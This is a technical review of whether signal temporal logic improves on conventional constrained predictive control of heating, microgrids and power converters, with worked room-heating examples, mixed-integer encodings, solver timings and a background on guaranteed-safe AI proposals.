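# Signal temporal logic in the control of buildings, microgrids and energy systems: does it improve on conventional constrained optimization?

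## Background: guaranteed-safe AI, predictive control and signal temporal logic

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for stating what measured quantities must do, and by when. A typical requirement is "if the room falls below 20 °C, it must return to at least 20 °C within an hour". Since 2014 researchers have put such requirements into controllers for heating and cooling, for microgrids (local networks of generators, storage and loads that can run connected to the main grid or alone) and, in 2026, for data centers. Controllers that respect limits existed long before STL. An engineer writes the limits directly as equations and inequalities, and an optimizer finds the cheapest way to operate within them. The question is whether STL makes an energy system safer or cheaper to run than this conventional method does.

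The question also bears on AI safety, where researchers proposed energy as an early test of guaranteed-safe AI.

### Guaranteed-safe AI

Guaranteed-safe AI is the proposal to accept an AI system's output only if a checked proof or bound shows that it meets a safety specification in a model of the world. The framework dates from 2024 and has three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings. The safety specification is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable. The verifier checks a proof that the system satisfies the specification in the world model. For a power grid, the world model would contain the equations that link generation and demand to voltage and frequency, and the specification might set a minimum voltage.

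A specification can also be probabilistic. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) gives the example of a limit of one in ten thousand on the probability that an AI controller harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing.

The argument for proofs over tests is that tests cover few situations. Dalrymple (2025), in *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts*, imagines a grid controller that passes tests for equipment failure in many kinds of weather, then fails when a transformer overheats in an unexpected heatwave just as clouds cut renewable output. A proof over all modeled conditions would cover that combination if the model includes it. Dalrymple acknowledges that the guarantee lasts only while the real grid stays consistent with the model, so operators would have to keep monitoring for deviations.

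Energy looked like a good place to start. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), a call for proposals from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, asked for domains that science already understands, where small errors in the starting conditions don't ruin predictions, where unreliability keeps AI out, and where an existing controller provides a baseline. Energy system optimization came first on its list of candidates. The physics of circuits and heat is old, the limits are numbers (volts, hertz, degrees), and savings show up on a bill. Published figures for that bill differ a good deal. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) put the cost of balancing Britain's grid at £7 billion over 2022/3, while Dalrymple wrote of over £3 billion a year. (Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the agency's revised thesis of May 2026, made cybersecurity the initial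 focus and kept energy among the domains for later.)

Dalrymple gives "never let voltage drop below X level" and "always maintain Y minutes of backup power" as examples of requirements to turn into mathematics. A control engineer would write either one as a single inequality that holds at every time step, without temporal logic. So if formal specifications help in energy, it must be because the requirements are more complicated than these, or because of the proof that the system meets them rather than the notation.

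### Model predictive control

Most of the controllers discussed here use model predictive control (MPC), which optimizes a plan over a limited future period, applies the first step, measures the system again and repeats.

A single heated room is enough to show the parts. Time runs in half-hour steps. The room temperature $T_k$ at step $k$ is the state. The heater power $u_k$, anywhere from 0 to 2 kW, is the input, which the controller chooses. The outdoor temperature $d_k$ is a disturbance, an influence the controller does not choose. Suppose that in each step the room loses a tenth of the difference between indoors and outdoors, and that each kilowatt of heating adds 1 °C:

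$$T_{k+1} = T_k + 0.1\,(d_k - T_k) + u_k$$

It is 19 °C inside and 9 °C outside. People arrive in an hour, and from then on the room must be at least 20 °C. The controller plans over a horizon of three steps. Its objective is to minimize total energy use. The constraints are the heater's limits, $T_2 \ge 20$ and $T_3 \ge 20$.

The cheapest plan is 1 kW for the first half hour, 2 kW for the second and 1.1 kW for the third. The room stays at 19 °C for the first half hour, reaches 20 °C as people arrive, and remains there. Heating late saves energy because a warmer room loses more heat, but the heater is too weak to do all the heating in the half hour before people arrive. If it stayed off for the first half hour, the room would reach only 19.1 °C by the time they arrived.

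The controller now applies the 1 kW, discards the rest of the plan and measures the temperature again. If sunshine has brought the room to 19.2 °C, the next step needs only 1.82 kW. If someone has left a window open and the room is at 18.8 °C, even full power brings it only to 19.82 °C on arrival. No plan then satisfies the constraints, so the optimization problem is infeasible. Engineers usually guard against this with a soft constraint, which lets the temperature fall short but adds a penalty to the objective. Another option is a requirement with a deadline. The rule "back to 20 °C within an hour" allows the room to be at 19.82 °C on arrival, because the heater can bring it above 20 °C half an hour later.

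Raman, Donzé and colleagues (2014), in *Model Predictive Control with Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, used the same structure for a simulated commercial building. The state consisted of room and wall temperatures, the inputs were the flow and temperature of the supply air, and the disturbances included the weather and heat generated indoors. They planned 24 half-hour steps ahead. They note that replanning like this does not guarantee the best long-run result, but that it tends to do well in practice and makes the system more robust to disturbances and modeling errors.

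### Signal temporal logic

*Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals* (Maler and Ničković, 2004) introduced STL for checking whether a signal behaves as it should, not for controlling a system. Linear temporal logic, which is older, deals with sequences of true-or-false facts. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) describes STL as extending it to continuous signals and explicit time limits.

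The smallest formula is a predicate $\mu$, a comparison such as $T - 20 \ge 0$. The grammar gives four ways to make larger formulas out of smaller ones, here $\varphi_1$ and $\varphi_2$: "not" (written $\neg\varphi_1$), "and" (written $\varphi_1 \wedge \varphi_2$), "or" (written $\varphi_1 \vee \varphi_2$) and "until", which carries a time interval $[a,b]$. The until formula $\varphi_1\,\mathbf{U}_{[a,b]}\,\varphi_2$ holds at time $t$ if $\varphi_2$ is true at some moment between $t+a$ and $t+b$, and $\varphi_1$ is true from $t$ up to that moment. An example would be "the backup generator runs until the battery is half full, which must happen within two hours". Two more operators follow from until:

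- "Eventually", $\mathbf{F}_{[a,b]}\,\varphi$, holds if $\varphi$ is true at some time in the interval. It is shorthand for $true\,\mathbf{U}_{[a,b]}\,\varphi$.
- "Always", $\mathbf{G}_{[a,b]}\,\varphi$, holds if $\varphi$ is true at every time in the interval. It is shorthand for $\neg\mathbf{F}_{[a,b]}\,\neg\varphi$.

Operators can nest. In half-hour steps, the rule about the cold room, applied to the next twelve hours, becomes

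$$\mathbf{G}_{[0,24]}\big((T < 20) \Rightarrow \mathbf{F}_{[0,2]}(T \ge 20)\big)$$

Checking this requires temperatures for 26 steps, not 24, because the temperature has two more steps to recover from a dip at the last step. In general, the upper time limits of nested operators add up, and Raman and colleagues choose a horizon at least as long as the sum.

The formula is weaker than it sounds, because a single reading of 20 °C meets the deadline. A room could be warm at one reading in three and freezing at the other two. In *Optimal Planning and Control under Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, Pan, Fang and Ren (2026) distinguish two kinds of task for mobile robots. "Always eventually" is a patrol task, in which the robot keeps returning to a place, while "eventually always" means that it gets there and stays. Maler and Ničković give an example of the second kind, in which a signal's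 absolute value must drop below 1 within 600 time units of a trigger and then remain there for at least 300. For the room, the equivalent is $\mathbf{F}_{[0,2]}\,\mathbf{G}_{[0,4]}(T \ge 20)$, which requires it to be warm within an hour and to stay warm for two hours after that. Most occupants would presumably want this version, but the English sentence doesn't specify which one is meant.

Besides a yes or no, STL gives a number. The robustness $\rho$ of a formula, which goes back to Donzé and Maler (2010), in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, is the margin by which a trajectory satisfies the formula (positive) or violates it (negative). For the predicate $T - 20 \ge 0$ it is simply $T - 20$. Negation flips the sign, "and" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" takes the larger. The temporal operators do the same along the time axis:

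$$\rho^{\mathbf{G}_{[a,b]}\varphi}(t) = \min_{t' \in [t+a,\,t+b]} \rho^{\varphi}(t') \qquad \rho^{\mathbf{F}_{[a,b]}\varphi}(t) = \max_{t' \in [t+a,\,t+b]} \rho^{\varphi}(t')$$

$$\rho^{\varphi_1\mathbf{U}_{[a,b]}\varphi_2}(t) = \max_{t' \in [t+a,\,t+b]} \min\Big(\rho^{\varphi_2}(t'),\ \min_{t'' \in [t,\,t']} \rho^{\varphi_1}(t'')\Big)$$

Take four readings, half an hour apart:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
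| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Temperature (°C) | 20.5 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 21.2 |
| Margin over 20 °C | +0.5 | −0.6 | −0.2 | +1.2 |

"Always at least 20 °C" has robustness min(0.5, −0.6, −0.2, 1.2) = −0.6, so the trace violates it by 0.6 °C. "Eventually at least 20 °C" has robustness max(0.5, −0.6, −0.2, 1.2) = 1.2, so the trace satisfies it by 1.2 °C. The robustness of the recovery rule, $\mathbf{G}_{[0,1]}\,\mathbf{F}_{[0,2]}(T \ge 20)$, is the smaller of two maxima. The largest margin is 0.5 in the hour starting at step 0 and 1.2 in the hour starting at step 1, so the robustness is 0.5 and the trace satisfies this rule despite the dip below 20 °C.

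(Some authors define predicates with ≥ and others, including Raman and colleagues, with >. The difference matters only when the robustness is exactly zero.)

A controller can maximize robustness, or use it to relax a requirement. When no plan satisfies the formula, Raman and colleagues suggest accepting a robustness slightly below zero, which works much like a soft constraint. But robustness is a crude measure, because a minimum does not reflect how long the cold lasts. If the last three readings had all been 19.4 °C, the robustness of "always at least 20 °C" would still be −0.6. Tumova and colleagues call this measure space robustness and distinguish it from time robustness, which measures how much delay or advance a signal can tolerate.

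An STL formula can serve as the safety specification in guaranteed-safe AI, and the model inside an MPC controller can serve as the world model. Proving that the controller meets the specification is harder. Synthesis means computing a controller from a model and a formal specification, or showing that none exists for that model. Tumova and colleagues note that verification and synthesis are generally undecidable for STL over continuous signals, meaning that no algorithm can settle every case. Predictive controllers avoid this by using fixed time steps and a finite horizon, but they ignore whatever happens between the steps. A plan that satisfies the formula under the forecast weather also doesn't prove that the formula will hold if the weather differs from the forecast.

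### Four questions for each study

Raman and colleagues argued for STL largely on grounds of convenience. Translating requirements into equations and inequalities by hand is cumbersome and must be repeated for each new problem, whereas software can translate an STL formula automatically. This saves engineering effort but won't lower an energy bill by itself. If a formula and a handwritten set of constraints allow exactly the same trajectories, and the model and cost function are the same, the best plan has the same cost. Any benefit in operation must come from a difference in the trajectories they allow or in how well the solver performs on each formulation. Four questions help to identify such a benefit.

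1. What does the formula require? A fixed limit at every step is an ordinary inequality. Deadlines, recoveries and either/or conditions are where STL has most to offer. The comfort rule of Raman and colleagues demands that, throughout the horizon, the temperature exceed a comfort level whenever the room is occupied. Since they assume the occupancy schedule is known in advance, this amounts to a plain lower limit at the occupied steps.

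2. Does it need binary variables? These are yes/no unknowns, which an optimization problem needs when the solver must choose between alternatives, such as which of several moments will satisfy an "eventually". They turn the problem into a mixed-integer program, in general much harder to solve than a linear one. Hirose, Mochiyama and Susuki (2026), in *Koopman Temporal Logic and Model Predictive Control of Nonlinear Systems*, ran into this with their earlier STL controller for a power converter, and devised a new logic partly in order to do without binary variables.

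3. What was the baseline? A gain over an on/off thermostat may show only that prediction and optimization work. To isolate the effect of the logic, the comparison has to be with conventional constrained optimization that uses the same model, horizon and cost.

4. Where did the test take place? In a simulation, the building or grid may obey the very equations that the controller uses for prediction, which flatters the controller. A hardware-in-the-loop test connects a real controller or device to a simulated plant running in real time. Real operation is the strongest evidence, but even there a measured saving can mislead: the finding of *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings* (2026), on heating, ventilation and air conditioning, is in its title.

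## How a timed requirement becomes constraints in a controller

An optimizer accepts constraints as equations and inequalities, so a program must first translate the STL requirement into that form. Raman and colleagues published the standard translation in 2014, and *Model Predictive Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Raman, Donzé and colleagues, 2017) gives the fullest account of it. The translated requirement and the model of the building or grid together form a mixed-integer linear program.

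A single heated room is again enough to show the steps. This time it is 0 °C outside, the heater can deliver up to 3 kW, and the room starts at 21 °C:

$$T_{k+1} = 0.9\,T_k + u_k, \qquad 0 \le u_k \le 3, \qquad T_0 = 21$$

The controller plans four half-hour steps and minimizes the sum of the four inputs. The room must be at least 20 °C at step 4, and it must also reach 20 °C at least once before that, at step 1, 2 or 3:

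$$\varphi = \mathbf{F}_{[1,3]}(T \ge 20)\ \wedge\ \mathbf{G}_{[4,4]}(T \ge 20)$$

### The yes/no encoding

The program creates a binary variable for every predicate at every time step. This formula has only one predicate, $T \ge 20$, so each step gets one variable $z_k$, which should be 1 if the room is warm enough at step $k$ and 0 if it isn't. Two inequalities enforce this:

$$T_k - 20 \le M z_k - \epsilon$$
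$$20 - T_k \le M(1 - z_k) - \epsilon$$

Here $M$ is a large constant and $\epsilon$ a tiny one. If $z_k = 1$, the second line becomes $T_k \ge 20 + \epsilon$. The first line then only says that the room is no more than about $M$ degrees above 20 °C, which is true anyway. If $z_k = 0$, the roles swap: the first line keeps the room below 20 °C and the second has no effect. $M$ just has to be larger than any difference that can occur. In two hours this room can cool to 13.8 °C at most and warm to 24.1 °C at most, so $M = 7$ is enough. (The $\epsilon$ keeps the temperature from sitting exactly on the limit. It is small enough to ignore in the figures below.)

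The predicate has to be linear in the temperatures and inputs, since otherwise these two lines would not be linear either.

Larger formulas get variables of their own. If $\psi$ combines $m$ smaller formulas with variables $z_1, \dots, z_m$, the rules are:

- "Not": $z^{\psi} = 1 - z_1$.
- "And": $z^{\psi} \le z_i$ for every $i$, and $z^{\psi} \ge 1 - m + \sum_i z_i$. So $z^{\psi}$ is 1 only if all the parts are 1.
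- "Or": $z^{\psi} \ge z_i$ for every $i$, and $z^{\psi} \le \sum_i z_i$. So $z^{\psi}$ is 1 as soon as one part is 1.

"Always" is an "and" over the time steps in its interval, and "eventually" is an "or" over them. "Until" combines the two. The variables added for these operators can be continuous between 0 and 1, because the inequalities force them to 0 or 1 once the predicates' variables are 0 or 1. A final constraint sets the variable for the whole formula to 1.

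For the room, all of this boils down to $z_4 = 1$ and $z_1 + z_2 + z_3 \ge 1$.

The number of binary variables is the number of predicates times the number of time steps. The twelve-hour recovery rule for the cold room has one predicate and uses readings at steps 0 to 26, so it needs 27 binary variables. With five-minute steps it would need 157. Tumova and colleagues say the main drawback of the approach is that this number grows with finer time steps, longer trajectories and more complex formulas.

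### What the room saves, and why

Adding up the model equation over the four steps gives the total heating in terms of the temperatures:

$$u_0 + u_1 + u_2 + u_3 = T_4 + 0.1\,(T_1 + T_2 + T_3) - 18.9$$

Each degree that the room drops at an intermediate step therefore saves 0.1. The heater's limits determine how far it can drop. To be at 20 °C at step 4, the room must be at 18.89 °C or more at step 3, since even full power adds only 3 °C. The cheapest plans under various rules are:

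| The room must be at least 20 °C at | $T_1$ | $T_2$ | $T_3$ | $T_4$ | Total heating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| every step | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 7.1 |
| steps 1 and 4 | 20 | 18 | 18.89 | 20 | 6.789 |
| steps 2 and 4 | 18.9 | 20 | 18.89 | 20 | 6.879 |
| steps 3 and 4 | 18.9 | 18.89 | 20 | 20 | 6.879 |
| step 4 only | 18.9 | 17.65 | 18.89 | 20 | 6.644 |

The STL formula permits any plan that meets the conditions in one of the three middle rows, so the optimizer picks the cheapest, which costs 6.789, about 4% less than staying at 20 °C throughout. The saving comes entirely from letting the room fall below 20 °C, which it does for an hour in the STL plan. The model, heater and optimizer are the same in every row. The "eventually" requirement raises the cost, because without it only step 4 would matter and the total would be 6.644.

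An engineer could write the same choice by hand, with three binary variables and four inequalities:

$$T_k \ge 20 - 7(1 - z_k) \ \text{ for } k = 1, 2, 3, \qquad z_1 + z_2 + z_3 \ge 1$$

together with $T_4 \ge 20$. Or she could skip the binary variables, solve three small linear programs (one for each middle row of the table) and keep the cheapest answer. Either way the result is 6.789. So if a study compares a controller that has an "eventually" in its formula with one that holds a fixed limit, any saving may just measure how much colder the room may get.

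Nested formulas are harder to expand by hand. Bahari Kordabad, Mamduhi and Soudjani (2026), in *Integer-Free Control Synthesis for Signal Temporal Logic via Ranked Implicants*, work through $\mathbf{G}_{[0,1]}\,\mathbf{F}_{[0,2]}$, the short version of the recovery rule. Picking one warm step for each of the two start times gives nine combinations, but only three remain after removing redundant ones: warm at step 1, warm at step 2, or warm at both step 0 and step 3. Such lists soon become too long to manage. With binary variables, even the twelve-hour rule needs only the inequality $z_k + z_{k+1} + z_{k+2} \ge 1$, repeated for $k$ from 0 to 24. The automatic translation saves the work of finding and checking this inequality.

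Raman and colleagues cite an earlier predictive controller for electrical loads on aircraft, developed by some of the same researchers. They wrote its STL-like requirements by hand as equations and inequalities, which also led to a mixed-integer linear program.

### Formulas that need no binary variables

Staying at 20 °C at every step requires only four ordinary inequalities and a linear program. Theorem 1 of Raman and colleagues generalizes this to formulas built only from linear predicates (or their negations), "and" and "always". Adding such a formula to a convex optimization problem keeps the problem convex.

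A set of permitted plans is convex if any weighted average of two permitted plans is also permitted. Requirements that combine linear predicates using only "and" and "always" produce a convex set. Each linear predicate permits the plans on one side of a flat boundary, and any weighted average of two plans on that side is also on that side. "And" and "always" impose several such conditions at once, so if two plans meet all of them, their weighted averages do too. When the model and objective are also linear, the problem is a linear program, which solvers can handle in polynomial time.

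The argument fails when a formula contains an "or". The plan that is warm at step 1 and the plan that is warm at step 3 both satisfy the room's formula. Their average has temperatures of 19.45, 18.44, 19.44 and 20 °C, which violates the formula because the first three are below 20 °C. Any set of plain linear inequalities that allows both plans also allows their average, so the solver needs yes/no variables here.

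To check whether the controller in a study of buildings or grids is conventional, we can write the formula out over the horizon and move every "not" inward until it stands directly before a predicate. If this leaves no "or" for the controller to decide, and the predicates are linear, the formula is a list of ordinary inequalities, and the controller is a conventional one described in a different notation.

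"If A then B" contains an "or", because it means "not A, or B". But when A is known in advance, as with an occupancy schedule, the "or" disappears. An absolute value can produce either an "and" or an "or". Keeping a deviation within ±0.1 Hz means two linear limits joined by "and", while keeping the size of a current above 40 A means two limits joined by "or". The theorem holds in one direction only, because an "or" sometimes has no effect: "at least 20 °C or at least 21 °C" means the same as "at least 20 °C".

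The yes/no encoding creates binary variables for every predicate, even in an "always" formula, which by the theorem doesn't need them. The newer encoding in *Mixed-Integer Programming for Signal Temporal Logic with Fewer Binary Variables* (Kurtz and Lin, 2022) creates them only where the formula has an "or". *Robustness-Based Synthesis for Time Window Temporal Logic Specifications via Mixed-Integer Linear Programming* (2026) reports the same pattern for a related logic, with no binary variables for its version of "always" and one per time step for its version of "eventually".

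### Keeping a deadline while replanning

A predictive controller discards most of its plan at every step, which causes trouble with deadlines. Suppose the room must recover within an hour, and the controller plans four steps ahead and applies this rule from the current step and from each of the next two. The room is at 18.89 °C. The cheapest plan is to hold that temperature for half an hour with 1.89 kW, use full power to reach 20 °C at step 2, and then switch off. The single warm reading at step 2 satisfies the rule from all three starting times.

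The controller applies the 1.89 kW, and half an hour later the room is still at 18.89 °C. The optimization problem is the same as before, so it has the same solution, and the room stays at 18.89 °C indefinitely. Every plan satisfies the formula because it has the room warm an hour later, but the actual temperatures violate the formula because the room never warms.

To fix this, the controller keeps past readings in the optimization problem. At the second step, it must still satisfy the rule as it applied half an hour earlier. Two of the three readings in that hour have already been taken and were too cold, so the room has to be at 20 °C at the next step, and full power is just enough to get it there.

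In Raman and colleagues' procedure, $H$ is the number of steps the inner formula looks ahead (two, for the recovery rule). The controller optimizes over a window of $2H$ steps and fixes the inputs already applied. During the first $H$ steps, the number of fixed inputs grows by one at each step. After that, the window slides forward and always contains $H$ past inputs. Raman and colleagues prove that if the solver finds a solution at every step, the whole run satisfies the "always" rule, however long it is. The proof assumes exact forecasts of the disturbances.

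A controller can store past values without temporal logic. An engineer who writes $z_k + z_{k+1} + z_{k+2} \ge 1$ by hand must include the values of $k$ that reach back into the past, or she will get the same endless postponement. The automatic translation helps prevent this easy mistake.

### The robustness encoding and solving times

The yes/no encoding treats a room at 20.1 °C and a room at 23 °C alike. Raman and colleagues give another encoding, which computes the formula's robustness inside the optimization problem. Each predicate gets a continuous variable for its margin, here $r_k = T_k - 20$. For an "and", the variable $r$ must equal the smallest of the margins $r_1, \dots, r_m$, and binary variables $p_i$ mark which one that is:

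$$\sum_i p_i = 1, \qquad r \le r_i, \qquad r \ge r_i - M(1 - p_i)$$

The first inequality keeps $r$ at or below every margin, and the second keeps it at or above the one margin with $p_i = 1$, so $r$ equals the smallest margin. An "or" works the same way with the largest margin. The last constraint requires the robustness of the whole formula to be positive. The operators, including every "and", now introduce the binary variables, whose number grows with the length of the formula.

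Problems with binary variables take longer to solve because the solver has to search over the variables' values. The usual method, branch and bound, starts by allowing each $z_k$ to be a fraction. For the room this gives a total of 6.644, which is only a lower bound because fractional values can satisfy $z_1 + z_2 + z_3 \ge 1$ without any of the three steps being warm. The solver then tries $z_1 = 1$ and gets 6.789, a valid solution. With $z_1 = 0$ the bound is still 6.644, so a better solution is still possible, and the solver splits again on $z_2$. Both branches give 6.879, which is worse than 6.789, so the solver stops. It has solved five linear programs to settle one three-way choice. In the worst case, each further binary variable doubles the work.

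Raman and colleagues timed both encodings on four small formulas. There was no building or grid involved: the optimizer could set three signals directly, over 30 steps of 0.025 seconds, and had to keep them as small as possible. The robustness version had to achieve a margin of 0.1. These are the times that Gurobi, a commercial solver, needed on a laptop:

| Formula | Yes/no encoding | Robustness encoding |
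| --- | --- | --- |
| Signal 1 stays above 0.1 for 0.1 s | 0.0070 s | 0.0085 s |
| The same, and signal 2 stays below −0.5 | 0.0115 s | 0.0229 s |
| For 0.5 s, signal 1 is always at most 0.1 s away from exceeding 0.1 | 0.0064 s | 0.1356 s |
| Within 0.2 s signal 1 exceeds 0.1, and within 0.1 s of that so do signals 2 and 3 | 0.2167 s | 238.6 s |

On the hardest formula, the robustness encoding took about 1,100 times as long, although it had only a little over twice as many constraints. Raman and colleagues found the reason hard to pinpoint, but they note that solvers rely on heuristics, which are bound to fail in some cases. For a controller, this unpredictability is arguably worse than slowness, because a small change to a formula can increase the solving time from a fraction of a second to minutes.

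Some of this computation is avoidable. Guaranteeing a margin only requires $r$ to be less than or equal to every part of an "and", which takes no binary variables. Kurtz and Lin use this and also number the alternatives of an "or" in binary, so that $N$ alternatives need about $\log_2 N$ variables. In a simulated mobile robot task with 50 time steps, their encoding reduced the number of binary variables from 2,616 to 166 and the solving time from 749 to 13.3 seconds. Results over 25 steps were mixed. In a task with many targets, their encoding used fewer than half as many binary variables but took five times as long to solve (16.8 seconds against 3.36).

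Others have tried to avoid the mixed-integer program. Bahari Kordabad and colleagues rank the alternatives by how promising they look, then solve an ordinary nonlinear problem for each in turn until one works. In simulations with groups of robots, the mixed-integer solver SCIP took 8 to 86 times as long when it succeeded, and it sometimes failed. In *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, Smith and Leahy (2026) still describe mixed-integer linear programming as the state of the art among methods that find a solution whenever one exists. Their alternative, which uses a solver for logical constraints, was faster than SCIP but slower than Gurobi.

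### Koopman temporal logic

For a building that replans every half hour, even 238.6 seconds might be tolerable. Power electronics allow far less time. In November 2026 Hirose and colleagues proposed Koopman temporal logic, which gets rid of the binary variables, and tried it on a simulated AC-DC converter of the kind used in aircraft. The supply runs at 400 Hz and the controller updates once per cycle, every 2.5 milliseconds. The converter should deliver 270 V. If the voltage, averaged over a cycle, goes above 280 V, it must return within two cycles, and until then the amplitude $I$ of the AC current must not fall below 40 A:

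$$(I \ge 40)\ \mathbf{U}_{[0,2]}\ (V \le 280)$$

In STL this "until" contains a choice, because the voltage can recover at any of three steps.

The new logic relies on the Koopman operator, which describes a nonlinear system by following functions of its state. The converter's equations contain the load's power divided by the voltage, so it helps to track the average of one over the voltage as a separate variable. If one tracks enough functions, generally infinitely many, their evolution is exactly linear. Hirose and colleagues prove that the robustness of a formula also evolves in this way, so they add it to the tracked variables and the model predicts it like a current or a voltage. The whole formula then becomes one linear inequality per predicted step, which requires the predicted robustness to be at least zero. With a quadratic objective, the optimization problem is a quadratic program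 without binary variables.

They measured the average time per control step on a desktop computer:

| Controller | quadprog | Gurobi |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Koopman temporal logic | 14.3 ms | 37.4 ms |
| STL with binary variables | – | 77.0 ms |
| No formula | 11.3 ms | 36.8 ms |

With the same solver, the new logic took about half as long as the mixed-integer version. The larger gap between 14.3 and 77.0 ms is partly due to a switch to quadprog, a solver that can't handle binary variables. Including the formula added almost no computing time. But all of these times are longer than the 2.5 ms between updates, so none of the controllers could have run the converter in real time on that computer.

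The controller is fast because its model is approximate. A computer can't track infinitely many functions, so the model has 511 variables, 500 of which are generic curve-fitting functions, and its matrices are estimated from 33,000 simulated transitions. Part of the model multiplies inputs by tracked variables. To keep the problem convex, the controller holds those variables at their current values for all five steps of the horizon. The constraint therefore uses a robustness value predicted by a fitted model, whereas the mixed-integer version calculates robustness from the predicted currents and voltages. The model also only approximates an "or" in the requirement. Its predicted robustness is a linear function of the planned inputs, so the permitted inputs form a convex set, but the inputs that truly satisfy an "or" often don't, as the averaging example shows. The permitted set therefore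 has flat boundaries where the true set may have corners or gaps.

This version has no margin for model error, unlike the group's mixed-integer controller from two months earlier. For that controller, described in *Formal Synthesis of Robust Koopman-Model Predictive Control*, Hirose, Mochiyama and Susuki (2026) tightened every predicate by an error bound. They used the same converter but a different formula, which concerned a voltage drop and an excessive current. The converter violated the formula with all three models they tried when the bound was zero, and the solver found no solution when the bound was too high, so they chose a value in between by trial and error. The controller took 338 ms per step on average.

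In the simulation of the new logic, a 30 V surge hit the converter. Both controllers with a formula brought the voltage below 280 V within the 5 ms allowed, and the one without a formula did not. However, the controller without a formula had no constraint on recovery, so the comparison shows that such a constraint works but does not show that temporal logic is needed to write one. An engineer could instead write the constraint by hand, requiring at most 280 V two cycles after the surge and at least 40 A until then. The controller already tracks voltage and current as variables, so these requirements would be linear inequalities. They would be slightly stricter than the formula, which also accepts a voltage that recovers earlier and then rises above the limit again. Hirose and colleagues did not test this alternative.

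The group has so far run the controller on real hardware only without temporal logic. In *Experimental Realization of Koopman-Model Predictive Control for an AC-DC Converter*, Hirose, Mochiyama and Susuki (2026) used it on a small 48 V converter, with ordinary linear limits on the current. The converter ran on a 50 Hz supply, which gave the controller 20 ms per update. After a sudden change in load, the controller kept the current within those limits, while the current swung widely under a conventional feedback controller. However, the conventional controller restored the voltage faster, in about 30 ms compared with 50 ms.

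## What conventional predictive control already achieves

Predictive controllers with handwritten constraints have run in real buildings since 2005. The improvement an STL controller can offer depends on which rules an engineer can already write by hand and how much the resulting controllers save.

### Comfort limits and penalties

A comfort rule that follows a known occupancy schedule is a lower limit that changes over time, with no binary variables:

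$$T_k \ge T^{\min}_k$$

Here $T^{\min}_k$ might be 20 °C at steps when the building is occupied and 16 °C at other steps. The width of a band around a target can vary in the same way. *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings* simulates a building whose temperature may deviate from its normal value by 1 °C while the occupants are at home and awake, and by 2 °C at other times.

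Someone has to supply the occupancy schedule. Pippia, Lago and colleagues (2020), in *Scenario-based Nonlinear Model Predictive Control for Building Heating Systems*, had no occupancy measurements for the building they simulated, so they assumed it was full during working hours and empty otherwise. An STL formula containing "if the room is occupied" would need the same assumption.

Hard limits can make the problem infeasible, as the open window did in the first heated-room example. The usual remedy is a slack variable $s_k$, which measures the shortfall:

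$$T_k \ge T^{\min}_k - s_k, \qquad s_k \ge 0$$

The objective then includes a penalty such as $w\sum_k s_k$ or $w\sum_k s_k^2$. In that example the room could reach only 19.82 °C by the time people arrived, so the slack is 0.18 °C and the solver returns a plan instead of an error.

Whether the penalty is linear or squared affects whether the plan fully meets the temperature requirement. In the four-step room from the previous section, with 20 °C required at every step, each degree of shortfall saves 1 unit of heating at the last step and 0.1 at each earlier step. With a linear penalty $w\sum_k s_k$ on the shortfalls $s_k$ and any $w$ above 1, the room stays at 20 °C whenever the heater can keep it there. A squared penalty always leaves the room slightly too cold, because the penalty for a small enough shortfall is less than the heating it saves. With $w = 10$, the optimal plan leaves the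 room 0.05 °C too cold at the last step and 0.005 °C too cold at the others.

If all steps share one slack variable, the penalty depends only on the coldest step. This is the same as letting the robustness of "always at least 20 °C" fall below zero and penalizing the shortfall. Using a separate slack variable for each step penalizes a long shortfall more than a short one of the same depth.

Blum, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Field demonstration and implementation analysis of model predictive control*, list all the constraints they used for two office floors in Berkeley, California. The room temperature limits of 22.2 and 23.2 °C were soft, with squared slack variables in the objective. The minimum airflow over the cooling coil, which protects the coil from freezing, was a hard constraint. The lower limit on supply air temperature was soft, because on cold days the required amount of outdoor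 air could make it impossible to meet. Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning*, likewise found that researchers often soften the limits on indoor temperature but mostly keep equipment limits hard.

### Timing rules written by hand

A ramp limit keeps a device from changing its output too quickly:

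$$-r \le u_k - u_{k-1} \le r$$

With $r = 0.5$, a heater running at 1 kW can go to 1.5 kW in the next step but not to 2 kW. This limit can be written as two linear inequalities, and it does not have to be part of the optimization problem. In Berkeley, the building's management system applied range and ramp limits to the optimizer's set points before passing them on.

Switching does need binary variables. Suppose a heat pump can run at anything from 1 to 3 kW, or not at all. Let $v_k$ be 1 when it is on and 0 when it is off:

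$$v_k \le u_k \le 3v_k, \qquad v_k \in \{0,1\}$$

The "or" here comes from the machine, so the binary variable is necessary with or without temporal logic.

Frequent starts wear out a compressor, so engineers often want it to stay on for at least $L$ steps once it has started, and off for at least $M$ steps once it has stopped:

$$v_k - v_{k-1} \le v_j \quad \text{for } j = k+1, \dots, k+L-1$$
$$v_{k-1} - v_k \le 1 - v_j \quad \text{for } j = k+1, \dots, k+M-1$$

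The left side of the first line is 1 only if the pump starts at step $k$, and then every $v_j$ on the right must be 1. Otherwise the left side is 0 or −1 and the line has no effect. The second line does the same for stopping. If $L = 3$ and the pump started one step (half an hour) ago, it must run now and for one more step. The controller therefore has to keep the pump's recent states in the problem, as it does past temperatures to enforce a deadline.

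In STL the first rule is "always, if the pump has just started, it stays on for the next $L-1$ steps". All the choices in this formula concern the pump's on/off states, which already have binary variables. The handwritten version is two lines long and adds no binary variables.

Some field trials have solved problems with integer variables. One trial listed by Blum and colleagues used an integer linear program to schedule when four rooftop units at a Florida shop switched on and off. Blum and colleagues' own software could not handle integer variables, which they call a key limitation.

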